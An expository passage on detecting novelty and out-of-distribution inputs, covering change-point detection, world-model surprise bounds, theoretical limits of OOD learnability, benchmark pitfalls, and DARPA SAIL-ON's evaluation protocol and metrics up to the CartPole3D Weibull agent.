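A cumulative sum signals that something has changed, but an agent that wants to relearn also needs to know which of its recent observations belong to the new conditions. Bayesian change-point detection estimates this by keeping a probability for every possible time since the last change. With each new observation, the detector does three things:

1. It splits each possibility in two. Either the current conditions continue or a change has just happened, with a fixed prior probability such as 1 in 100.
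2. It multiplies each possibility by the probability that it gave to the new observation. A possibility in which the conditions began 40 steps ago bases its prediction on the last 40 observations, and one in which they have just changed uses a broad prior guess.
3. It rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

Suppose that each of the next observations has a probability of 0.02 under the old conditions and 0.2 under the new ones. If the prior chance of a change is 1 in 100 at each step, the probability that a change has happened is 9% after one such observation, 53% after two and 92% after three. After the third, most of the probability is on a change just before the first observation.

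The method needs more computation and more assumptions to produce this extra information. The designer has to specify how often changes happen and, at least roughly, what observations might look like afterwards. Change-point detection can run on raw observations or on surprisals. The smart-home agent in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, by Holder, Eaves and colleagues, runs it on surprisals.

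### Comparing predictions with outcomes

To notice a change like the swapped pens at the animal shelter, a detector needs a model that predicts what follows from an action. Some agents already learn one, called a world model, so they can practise without acting in the real environment. It is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the chosen action. A detector can compare these predictions with what happens, and planners can make a similar comparison using a symbolic model written as explicit rules.

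*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector built on DreamerV2, an agent with a learned world model. DreamerV2 summarises its past observations and actions as a history h_t, receives an image x_t and forms a compact description z_t of the current state. It predicts z_t twice, once from the history alone and once from both the history and the image. If the world behaves as usual, seeing the image should change the prediction very little. The agent's surprise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions.

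A detector would normally need a threshold for this surprise, but choosing one takes some idea of how large the novelties will be. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead compute a limit from the model itself at every step. They run it again with an empty history h_0, and raise an alarm when this inequality fails:

KL[p(z_t|h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t|h_t)] ≤ KL[p(z_t|h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t|h_0)] − KL[p(z_t|h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t|h_0, x_t)]

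The left side is the surprise. The first term on the right measures how far off the model would be with no information, and the second measures how far off it would be with only the image. With a useful history, the prediction should be much closer to the full description than it would be with no information.

Suppose the description records only whether a door is open, and the agent has just turned the right key. The model gives "open" a probability of 0.9 from the history and 0.5 with no information. If the door opens, the probability is 0.9 from the image alone and 0.95 in the full description. The surprise is 0.02 and the limit is 0.48, so there is no alarm. If the door stays shut, the image alone gives 0.1 and the full description 0.05. The limit is still 0.48, but the surprise is 1.99, so the detector raises an alarm because the history now gives a worse prediction than no information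 does.

The method has no threshold to tune, but its theoretical justification assumes an almost perfectly trained model, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents on a grid world, four Atari games and four simulated control tasks, then moved them to altered versions for 300 episodes each. They compared the bound with RIQN, an earlier detector that feeds the prediction errors of several models into cumulative sums. The bound's false positive rate was at most 1% in every unaltered environment, while RIQN's averaged 31% on the Atari games and 28% on the control tasks, even after tuning.

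| Change | Delay in steps, bound | Delay in steps, RIQN | AUROC, bound | AUROC, RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | 0.01 or less | 2.9 | at least 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Seaquest: altered gravity | 45.8 | 157.3 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Boxing: one-armed boxer | 52.6 | 347.5 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Walker: slight noise | 17.6 | 2.7 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Quadruped: more damping | 112.9 | 103.0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

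The bound detected visible changes almost at once but was much less reliable on subtle changes in how bodies move. On the damped quadruped, its score was no better than chance, probably because it evaluates each step separately and doesn't accumulate weak evidence. RIQN does accumulate evidence and was quicker on several control tasks, though a detector that raises many false alarms also tends to have short delays. A cumulative sum of the world model's surprise might combine the advantages of both, but it would need a threshold.

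The choice of world model also affects detection speed. On Freeway, a version of the bound for a transformer-based model took 3 to 13 steps to detect changes that the DreamerV2 version detected immediately. The agent's uncertainty about what to do had little relation to the surprise, so it could not replace a world model.

A detector based on a world model can also flag something that was always in the environment if the agent rarely saw it in training. In one grid-world test, the novelty was a goal that no longer worked, and the bound's accuracy was only 0.49. The agent had learned to cross the map from left to right and had hardly ever seen the door from behind, so the detector flagged that view as new. When Zollicoffer and colleagues trained the agent from both sides, accuracy rose to 0.91.

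## What a detector trained only on known data cannot know

Detectors based on distance, uncertainty or surprise mostly learn from familiar data alone. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the largest group of them, the ones built on a trained classifier, unsuited to the task in principle. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for separating its own classes.
2. A novel input can therefore produce ordinary features, so distance in feature space does not show whether an input is out-of-distribution.
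3. Doubt about which known label fits is not the same as doubt about whether any of them fits.
4. The usual remedies leave this mismatch in place.

They conclude that such detectors make errors that no choice of score can remove, though they don't think the task itself is hopeless. A dog is plainly different from a truck, but a classifier trained to tell cars from trucks doesn't need to represent that difference.

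### Features that overlap and features that distract

To demonstrate the problem, Li and colleagues trained a small network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, and they then showed it photographs of dogs. Training had not rewarded the network for telling dogs from cats, and the dogs' features fell almost entirely among the cats'. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

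Li and colleagues next estimated how much the features of familiar and novel images overlap in ImageNet networks. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both kinds of image and tested it on further images of both kinds. The oracle still made errors on the harder sets, even though it had trained on novel images, which no real detector can do. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible for any method that uses the same features. That is a little too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. A detector with a curved boundary could in principle isolate a cluster of novel images surrounded by familiar ones.

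Even when the features differ, a detector has to find the differences that matter. Li and colleagues pooled the familiar and novel features, kept only the directions in which they varied most, and chose the number of directions that gave the best result. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. On vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle.

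The choice of directions did not transfer to other kinds of new images. On one transformer, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD, the hand-picked set of new classes, improved detection of that set but worsened detection of textures and nature photographs. The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM, which are designed to discount uninformative directions using familiar data alone, improved detection little or not at all on the transformers.

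Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap for a different signal, how a network's output changes when parts of the network are switched off. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on both familiar and novel data separated the two with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector trained only on familiar data matched it. When the novel class was newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 0.88 and the detectors 0.51 to 0.60.

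Known data can still help a detector discard some distracting directions. Without using novel examples, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the main directions of variation in the training features, which broadly improved detection on convolutional networks. Choosing the directions separately for each predicted class helped on fine-tuned transformers.

### Doubt about the wrong thing

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and a good classifier should be unsure. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores separated these familiar photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also made the opposite error, and were so confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, that the scores separated them from familiar images no better than chance. Across 14 networks and three sets of novel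 images, the highest softmax probability, the maximum logit, entropy and energy each had an average miss rate above 60%.

The connection between logits and familiarity can even reverse. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict patients' survival from scans. The logits were strongly negative for familiar scans and less so for unfamiliar ones, so the energy score tended to rank the familiar scans as novel.

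Not every miss in these experiments is a failure. Li and colleagues also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The uncertainty scores missed at least 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions. But those pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data, so accepting them is right if the model answers correctly.

### What the usual remedies change

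Combining distance with uncertainty helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets. When familiar and novel inputs have the same features, they also have the same logits, so combining the two measures doesn't help tell them apart.

Li and colleagues object to ensembles, and to Bayesian methods in general, because disagreement between models shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited data the models would all agree, but novel inputs would still exist. Detection did get worse with more training data in their experiment, which kept the features fixed and estimated only the last layer's weights. Enough data will determine those weights, but no amount of familiar data determines how a flexible network behaves far from that data. The members of a deep ensemble could therefore go on disagreeing there, though nothing in their training ensures that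 they will.

Outlier exposure adds examples of novel inputs to the training set. The network minimises

L = E_in[CE(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[CE(f(x′), u)]

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and f(x) is the network's list of probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on familiar images x with labels y. In the second, x′ is an outlier, u gives every known class the same probability, and α sets the weight. If the cat-and-dog network gives a training picture of a truck a probability of 0.95 for "dog", the second term is 1.52α. If it gives 0.5 to each class, the term falls to its minimum of 0.69α.

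When Li and colleagues trained a network this way on photographs in ten categories, it detected most sets of new classes better than before, but it did not get better at detecting handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. The network also became less accurate on familiar images, and its accuracy fell by more than 10% on noisy or blurred pictures of the known classes and on pictures of them from other collections. Training a network to be unsure about a wide range of unusual pictures can also make it unsure about unusual pictures of the classes it knows.

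Adding an "unseen" class has a similar limit. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unseen". It put bottles and cans in the "unseen" class but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Larger models help. With the maximum logit as the score, the miss rate on ImageNet-OOD was 80% for a ResNet-50 and 45% for the largest DINOv2 network. Even with that network's features, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, and the best practical detector did worse than the oracle.

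Generative models avoid the classifier altogether, but they estimate only half of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is novel are

P(novel | x) / P(familiar | x) = π/(1 − π) · p_out(x)/p_in(x)

where π is the share of novel inputs, and p_in and p_out are the densities of familiar and novel inputs. Familiar data provide an estimate of p_in but none of p_out or π.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar values drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and novel values from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar values has an AUROC of 0.86, because it assigns −2 and 2 the same density. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, reaches 0.92, the highest possible, because it assigns larger values a lower density. They take this as evidence against using density. But if the novel values were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's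 AUROC would be 0.08 and the perfect model's would still be 0.86. An accurate density model is therefore a reasonable choice for a designer who knows nothing about the novel inputs, although any reliable knowledge about them would allow a better choice.

The same conflict appears with real images. Li and colleagues deliberately worsened the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score by moving its covariance matrix towards the identity matrix, and detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

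### When detection can be learned

These experiments concern particular networks and scores. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any algorithm could succeed. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error any available classifier could achieve. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and novel data the designer considers possible.

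Overlap between the two groups rules this out. Suppose a network's features take only three values, a, b and c. Half of the dogs have value a and half b, while half of the foxes have value b and half c. If α is the share of foxes among the inputs, a detector that accepts b makes errors on α/2 of the inputs, and one that rejects b makes errors on (1 − α)/2. Accepting b is therefore better with 10% foxes and worse with 90%. The training data contain only dogs, so they give no information about α. If foxes make up 90% of the inputs, a learner that accepts b has an error rate of 45%, when rejecting b would have given 5%.

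Fang and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let R_in(h) be classifier h's error on familiar inputs and R_out(h) its error on novel ones, and write "min" for the lowest value that the available classifiers can reach or approach. Detection is learnable only if, for every α,

min_h [(1 − α)R_in(h) + αR_out(h)] = (1 − α) min_h R_in(h) + α min_h R_out(h)

The condition requires a single classifier to come close to the best possible result on familiar and novel inputs at the same time. In the example of the dogs and foxes, the right side is 0 for every α, because a classifier that accepts everything makes no errors on dogs and one that rejects everything makes no errors on foxes. The left side is 0.25 when α is 0.5, so the condition fails. Therefore, no algorithm can handle every conceivable combination of familiar and novel data.

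Ruling out overlap is not enough. A finite sample leaves gaps between the training points, and novel inputs could lie in any of them. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- The set of available classifiers has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of its flexibility.
- For every input, at least one of the classifiers would reject it.
- There is no limit on the number of inputs that a classifier can accept.

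A finite VC dimension normally makes ordinary supervised learning possible. When familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, novelty detection with fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this requirement, but even a small colour image has 3,072 values, each at one of 256 levels, which allows about 10^7,398 different images. In the worst case, a learner would have to see most of the familiar images.

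Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions. One is that the familiar distribution has only finitely many candidates and that, for each candidate, one classifier comes close to the best result whatever the novel data are. Another is that a minimum distance separates familiar from novel inputs, as with far-OOD images. If the input space is also bounded and the known classes are learnable, the nearest-neighbour detector's error approaches the minimum as data accumulate. Fang and colleagues leave open the question of near-OOD detection, where familiar and novel inputs may overlap. In a later version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, so the difficulty remains even when no threshold has to be chosen.

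Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach more hopeful conclusions in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*. They allow the number of examples needed to vary from problem to problem and place no limit on the classifiers available.

| Assumption about familiar and novel inputs | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| They never overlap | Not in general |
| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | Not in general, with two or more features |
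| More than a known minimum distance separates them | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the density of one group varies smoothly, within a known limit | Yes |

Their basic algorithm accepts an input only if it would not be novel under any possibility consistent with the training data. With a guaranteed gap of τ, the algorithm accepts everything within τ of a training example, much like a nearest-neighbour detector. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks often have helpful properties like this gap.

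The guarantee is hard to use for dogs and foxes. Some gap in pixel space may well separate their photographs, but the detector would need a training picture within that distance of nearly every future dog picture. Because each picture has thousands of pixel values, that would take an impractical number of training pictures. A network's features make the problem smaller by ignoring most of the variation between pictures, but this can also remove the gap, as it did for the dogs and cats.

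### How benchmarks flatter detectors, and sometimes the reverse

Detectors often perform well in tests, but several common ways of building those tests make the results look better than they should.

Zhang and colleagues report that in several influential papers, including the original paper on the Mahalanobis score and Liang and colleagues' paper on ODIN, detectors were tuned on the novel images used to test them. *OpenOOD v1.5* uses separate novel images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers shared categories with the test outliers, which turned detection into ordinary classification for methods that train on outliers.

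Pretraining can have the same effect. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although their accuracy on the known classes hardly differed. The classes in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already learned from pictures of them.

Most benchmarks also leave out unusual images of known classes. When Zhang and colleagues added such images to the known-class test images, every current approach performed much worse. A detector that flags anything odd does well only when all the images of known classes look ordinary.

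Errors in the test sets can also make detectors look worse than they are. Balachandran cites research that found objects from known classes in more than half of the images in some popular "novel" sets. A detector that correctly accepts such an image as known is marked as having missed a novel one. When Rozumnyi and colleagues cleaned 11 older test sets, the average miss rate of the best detectors fell from 22.6% to 12.2%.

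Balachandran found a more extreme case in a test on scanned business documents. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, far worse than guessing, because memos, the supposedly novel class, were in the training data. With memos removed from training, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A check of 24 standard dataset pairs found no sign that this mistake is common.

The choice of novel images matters more than any of these errors. EVA02-L did best on other test sets, missing an average of 21.2% of their novel images, but it missed 65.0% of the 655 hard images that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected from within ImageNet. ASH, which did well on far-OOD images in *OpenOOD v1.5*, did badly on the hard images, where one version's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 across the eight networks tested. The earlier test used a different network, so the drop is not due to the images alone.

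### Which premises survive

Training rewards a classifier only for learning what separates its classes, but the network also learns other features. The oracle could separate most novel images from familiar ones, particularly with features from broadly trained networks. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally improves detection. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks is a worst case because it has few classes and the novel class closely resembles one of them.

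The distinction between unfamiliar inputs and inputs with odd features or uncertain labels always holds. Scores that measure odd features or label uncertainty can still be useful, because they can correlate with novelty. But the strength of that correlation depends on the network and the novel inputs, and it can't be measured using familiar data alone.

Training a detector on examples of novel inputs clearly helps when later ones resemble them, and sometimes when they differ a little. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) trained a detector for CT scans on four sets of unsuitable scans and found that it also worked on two sets it had not seen. This is a modest extension, because all six sets are CT scans and one of the new ones appears to come from the same archive as a training set. Such a detector could be very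 useful in a hospital, which can list many of the wrong scans that might reach its software, though the designers of a self-driving car cannot make such a complete list.

Every detector trained only on known data assumes something about where novel inputs will fall, such as that they lie far from the training examples or produce weak logits. This assumption often holds for far-OOD images, but the known data cannot confirm it.

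## How SAIL-ON defined novelty and scored its agents

A convincing test of a novelty detector needs novelties that its designers did not choose and could not prepare for, and SAIL-ON set out to provide such tests. In DARPA's announcement of the program, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), program manager Ted Senator asked how an AI system would cope if the rules of chess changed mid-game, for example to let rooks move like bishops. He wanted systems to recognise that the world had changed, characterise the change, adapt to it and update their model of the world.

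Holder and colleagues report that DARPA chose ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them. The agents played Angry Birds, Monopoly, Minecraft and the shooting game ViZDoom, and balanced a pole on a moving cart in a simulation called CartPole. Other tests involved recognising images and human activities. By the end, every agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three of these domains and in a separate military one.

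### The firewall

In its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA objected that researchers often tested their systems on novelties they had created themselves. Designers who know which novelties will appear can build in the answer, even unintentionally. If they expect extra dice in Monopoly, they can have the agent count the dice before each game. The agent will then detect extra dice perfectly, but this is no evidence that it can detect changes the designers did not think of. Image detectors tuned on their own test images have the same problem.

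SAIL-ON therefore put a firewall between the teams that built agents and the teams that evaluated them. The evaluation teams wrote software that generated novelties, and they kept the ones used in the tests secret. An organisation could apply for both roles, but only if it explained how it would prevent its own agent from gaining an advantage.

The separation was not complete. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), who describe the Monopoly trials in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, periodically released a few of their about 45 to 50 novelties to help the agent teams prepare for the next evaluation on the rest. They also trusted the teams not to exploit technical cues in the software. DARPA's plan had the agent teams help revise the list of novelty types, so they knew the categories but not the particular changes. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes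 the results hard for peer reviewers to verify.

### Eight types of novelty

The program's final list of types, with Holder and colleagues' examples from chess, runs from single things to the workings of the whole world.

| Type | What changes | Example from chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that don't act by themselves | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Things that do act by themselves | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
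| Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | How things affect one another | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes one of the agent's own |
| Environment | Conditions that don't belong to any one thing | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
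| Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Series of changes that no agent directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

DARPA had published its first list as a prototype and asked for corrections. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, by Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), still uses "rules" instead of "environment". It also reports that the teams graded novelties as easy, medium or hard.

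The type of a novelty does not indicate whether it matters. In Monopoly, a player must own every property of a colour before building houses on any of them, and Boardwalk and Park Place are the only two blue ones. Kejriwal and Thomas point out that if Boardwalk alone turns lime green, each property's owner can start building on it at once. If both turn lime green, the game is the same as before. Both novelties change the colour of an object, but only the first calls for different play.

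### The world, the observation and the agent

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues proposed a formal framework for such cases in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2021). They look for novelty in three places: the world itself, what the agent observes of it, and the agent's internal state. Let E be the set of world states that have occurred so far. A new state w′ is a world novelty if

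min_{w∈E} D_w(w, w′) > δ_w

Here D_w is a measure of dissimilarity and δ_w is a threshold, both chosen to suit the task. The condition means that the new state differs from every earlier state by more than δ_w. An observation novelty meets the same condition, with a measure D_o and a threshold δ_o applied to the agent's sensor output. An agent novelty occurs when the agent can't match its observation to any state it knows, or classifies the observation as novel.

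In CartPole, the world includes gravity, the length of the pole and the strength of each push. The agent receives only four numbers: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. To compare two CartPole worlds, Boult and colleagues start both from the same observation, take the same action in each, and average the squared difference between the next observations over many steps. Stronger gravity makes the pole move differently, so it counts as a novelty in both the world and the observation.

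A change can be one kind of novelty without being another. If the simulation contains a second cart that the agent can't see and that never touches the first, a change to the second cart is a world novelty but not an observation novelty. Boult and colleagues call this imperceptible. A transmission glitch in a video of an unchanging scene produces a faux novelty, because the observation is new but the world is not. The swapped pens at the animal shelter are an imperceptible novelty if the gate system receives only pictures of the animals.

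To measure whether a change matters, Boult and colleagues use regret, the loss from the agent's action a minus the loss from the best available action a*:

R(x, a) = ℓ(x, a) − ℓ(x, a*)

The loss in CartPole is 1 if the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track, and 0 otherwise. In tests, moderate changes to gravity or to the strength of the push did not affect the performance of a near-optimal agent that could not adapt, even though it kept predicting with the old values. A steady sideways force on the cart did lower its performance, because it changes which way the agent should push.

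Regret measures how much better the agent could have done, not how much harm the change did. If the sideways force is stronger than the agent's push, the pole falls whatever the agent does. Every action then has the same loss, so regret is zero even though the change is disastrous. A Monopoly agent that overlooks the chance to build on a lime-green Boardwalk may win as often as before and still have regret above zero.

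### Nuisance novelty

A nuisance novelty is a real change that does not affect the agent's performance at its task. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World*, by Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2022), gives the example of a person dancing in a shirt whose colour never appeared in training. The right label is still "dancing", but a system may mistake the new colour for a new activity.

| Change | Could the agent notice it? | Effect on performance | Nuisance? |
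|---|---|---|---|
| The cart has a new colour | No, it receives only positions and speeds | None | Yes |
| Gravity is moderately stronger | Yes, from how the pole moves | None for a near-optimal agent | Yes |
| A steady force pushes the cart sideways | Yes, from how the cart moves | Worse | No |
| Boardwalk and Park Place both turn lime green | Yes | None | Yes |
| Boardwalk alone turns lime green | Yes | New ways to win and lose | No |

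The formal definition is different. Boult and colleagues call a novelty a nuisance if the world regret, calculated with full knowledge of the world, disagrees significantly with the observation regret, calculated from what the agent can observe. *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a change in the cart's colour. If the evaluators count only how long the pole stays up, both regrets are zero, and the new colour is not a nuisance in the formal sense. If they also penalise the agent for failing to report the change, the observation regret stays at zero but the world regret becomes positive, because the agent loses points for missing a change that it could not see and did not need to know about.

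Boult, Windesheim and colleagues turn the definition into a statistical test. They define the agent's regret as the share of time the pole is not balanced, and measure its mean and standard deviation for a baseline agent in the normal world. A novelty is a nuisance if the agent's regret stays within two standard deviations of that mean while the world regret moves more than two standard deviations from its own normal mean. Their baseline agent kept the pole up for an average of 160 of 200 steps, a regret of 0.20. If the standard deviation were, for example, 0.05, an agent with a regret of 0.26 in the altered world would count as unaffected, but one with a regret of 0.35 would not.

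### One trial

Before a trial, the SAIL-ON agent and a baseline agent both train on the normal version of the domain. The baseline is a good conventional agent that has no means of handling novelty. The trial then proceeds as follows:

1. Both agents go through a series of normal episodes, such as games or levels, and the evaluators record their performance.
2. At a point that the agent's designers don't know, the evaluators introduce the novelty. It stays until the end of the trial.
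3. After every episode, the SAIL-ON agent reports how probable it thinks it is that the world has changed. A value above its threshold counts as an alarm.
4. Performance typically drops for both agents. The SAIL-ON agent tries to recover, using only what it learns as the episodes go by.
5. The evaluators reset the agent, so that it carries nothing over to the next trial.

Pinto, Renz and colleagues, who set out this protocol in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (2022), assume that the agents know there will be only one change per trial, which makes the task easier than it would be outside the laboratory. In their Angry Birds experiment, each trial had 10 to 20 normal levels followed by 100 novel ones, and they ran 50 trials for each of 18 novelties. A Monopoly trial in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) consisted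 of 100 games against three programmed opponents. The novelty can also vary within a trial, as in Kejriwal and Thomas's example of drawing a new number of dice, from three to five, before each game.

### The measures

Three measures concern detection. For T trials, of which N are correctly detected,

CDT = N / T

FP = (trials with an alarm before the novelty) / T

detection delay = (1/N) Σ n_t

A correctly detected trial has no alarm before the novelty and at least one after it. The sum includes only these trials, and n_t is the number of novel episodes before the first alarm in trial t.

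Two further measures concern adaptation. Write P for average performance, with α for the SAIL-ON agent, β for the baseline, and "pre" and "post" for the episodes before and after the change. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) and performance task improvement (PTI) are

NRP = P_α,post / P_β,pre

PTI = P_α,post / (P_α,post + P_β,post)

An NRP of 1 means the agent does as well after the change as the baseline did before it. A PTI of 0.5 means the agent and the baseline do equally well after the change. Evaluators calculate both measures over all the novel episodes and over the first 10% of them. They also calculate PTI over the last 10%.

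The performance measure depends on the domain, and may be, for example, the share of games won. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a scenario in which an agent scores 1 for completing its mission, 0 for failing, and 0.5 if it detects the novelty but understands it only well enough to justify aborting. In this scenario, an agent can therefore earn points for detecting novelty even when it does not adapt.

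Here is an invented Monopoly trial of 100 games, in which the novelty arrives at the start of game 21.

| Games | SAIL-ON agent's wins | Baseline's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 (normal) | 14 (70%) | 12 (60%) |
| 21–28 (first 10% after the change) | 2 (25%) | 2 (25%) |
| 29–92 | 40 (62.5%) | 20 (31%) |
| 93–100 (last 10%) | 6 (75%) | 2 (25%) |
| 21–100 (all novel games) | 48 (60%) | 24 (30%) |

The agent raises its first alarm after game 26.

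| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | no alarm in games 1–20, one after | 1 of 1 |
| FP | no alarm in games 1–20 | 0 of 1 |
| Detection delay | games 21–25 pass without an alarm | 5 |
| NRP, overall | 0.60 / 0.60 | 1.00 |
| NRP, initial | 0.25 / 0.60 | 0.42 |
| PTI, overall | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30) | 0.67 |
| PTI, initial | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) | 0.50 |
| PTI, final | 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25) | 0.75 |

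*NovPhy* (2023), a later set of Angry Birds tests, counts the episode in which the agent raises the alarm in the delay, which would make it 6. The initial and final figures each come from only eight games, so one win changes the agent's win rate by 12.5 percentage points, and evaluators therefore need many trials.

### What the measures can hide

Pinto and colleagues introduced the detection measures because ordinary ones can give high scores to agents that detect novelty poorly. With 15 normal levels and 100 novel ones, an agent that raises an alarm on every level is right 87% of the time, although its alarms carry no information. In their experiment, two agents both had an F1 score (a standard summary of detection accuracy) of 0.96 on one novelty, but one had correctly detected every trial while the other had raised a false alarm in 16% of them.

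The delay can mislead because it leaves out failures. For another Angry Birds novelty, an agent correctly detected the change in 54% of trials, with an average delay of 53 levels, and missed it in the rest. Counting each miss as a delay of 100 levels, the full length of the novel phase, would raise the average to about 75. Leaving out failures can even reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent detects five easy novelties after 2 games each and five hard ones after 40 games each, for an average delay of 21 games. A second agent detects the easy ones just as fast but misses all the hard ones. Its average delay is 2 games, so it looks ten times faster even though it detected none of the novelties sooner than the first agent did.

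An agent can also get a substantial CDT by chance. In trials with 20 normal and 80 novel games, an agent that ignored the games and had a 2% chance of raising an alarm after each one would have a CDT of about 53%. It would also raise false alarms in 33% of trials, so a CDT means little without the FP figure.

A longer normal phase gives an agent more opportunities for a false alarm, so it can affect CDT even though the formula doesn't contain the number of normal episodes. Pinto and colleagues describe CDT as independent of that number, but an agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each game would spoil 18% of trials with 20 normal games and 39% of trials with 50. CDT figures from domains with different trial lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

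NRP depends on how well the agent played initially and on whether the novelty makes the task harder. In the invented trial, the agent's win rate fell from 70% to 60%, but its NRP was 1.00 because NRP compares the agent with the weaker baseline. That score could be mistaken for full recovery. If a novelty makes high scores impossible, NRP stays low however well the agent adapts. Pinto and colleagues observed this in Angry Birds, where one agent fell far short of the baseline's earlier scores but clearly outperformed the baseline on the same novel levels.

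PTI avoids the second problem by comparing both agents under the new conditions. But a PTI above 0.5 doesn't prove that an agent adapted, since the same ratio for the normal games in the invented trial is 0.54. An agent may be better than the baseline, or play in a way that doesn't depend on what changed. The rise from 0.50 to 0.75 is better evidence, because the agent improved during the novel games while the baseline did not.

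## SAIL-ON detectors that modelled normal observations

Some SAIL-ON agents detected novelty by learning what observations look like in the normal world and raising an alarm when new observations no longer fit that pattern. Many image detectors work on the same principle. Agents built this way took part in blind trials on a simulated cart and in smart homes. Other researchers tested similar detectors on fixed collections of game images, photographs and videos.

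### The Weibull agent in CartPole3D

CartPole3D is a version of the pole-balancing task in which the cart moves across a floor and balls bounce inside the walls. The agent can push the cart in four directions or leave it alone. An episode lasts up to 200 steps, and at each step the agent receives 37 to 73 numbers giving the positions of the walls and the positions and speeds of the cart, the pole and the balls. A team in Colorado built the agent that Boult and colleagues describe, while a team at Washington State University designed the novelties and kept them secret.

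The agent chooses a push by simulating each possible action one or two steps ahead. It prefers actions that keep the pole upright and the cart away from collisions. It also compares the simulation's predictions with what happens next. The predictions are noisy even in the normal world, because the agent receives truncated numbers and can't restore the simulator's exact state from them.

Detection works as follows:

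1. Before the trials, the team runs the normal world 3,000 times and records 64 measures over the first 40 steps of each run. They comprise 34 summaries of starting positions, 9 of speeds and 21 prediction errors.
2. For each measure, the team fits a Weibull curve to the 100 most extreme values. The curve converts any new value into a probability that it is too extreme to be normal.
3. During a trial, the agent adds up the 64 probabilities at every step.
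4. After each episode, it compares the mean and standard deviation of these sums with those from normal episodes.
5. It accumulates the results over episodes, so that weak evidence can build up and the effect of an occasional collision is smoothed out.

The comparison in the fourth step uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two bell curves. If the sums have mean μ_n and standard deviation σ_n in normal episodes, and μ_t and σ_t in the new one, the divergence is

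KL = log(σ_n/σ_t) + (σ_t² + (μ_t − μ_n)²)/(2σ_n²) − 1/2

If both standard deviations are 0.1 and the normal mean is 0.1, an episode with a mean of 0.15 has a divergence of 0.125, and one with a mean of 0.3 has a divergence of 2. Quadrupling the shift in the mean multiplies the divergence by sixteen.

If the pole falls early, the episode contains too few steps for a reliable comparison. The agent therefore also raises its estimated probability that the world has changed after several failures in a row, by an amount that Boult and colleagues describe as ad hoc.

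The evaluators ran 90 trials for each of four types of novelty, with 200 episodes per trial. The agent raised no early alarm in any of the 360 trials.

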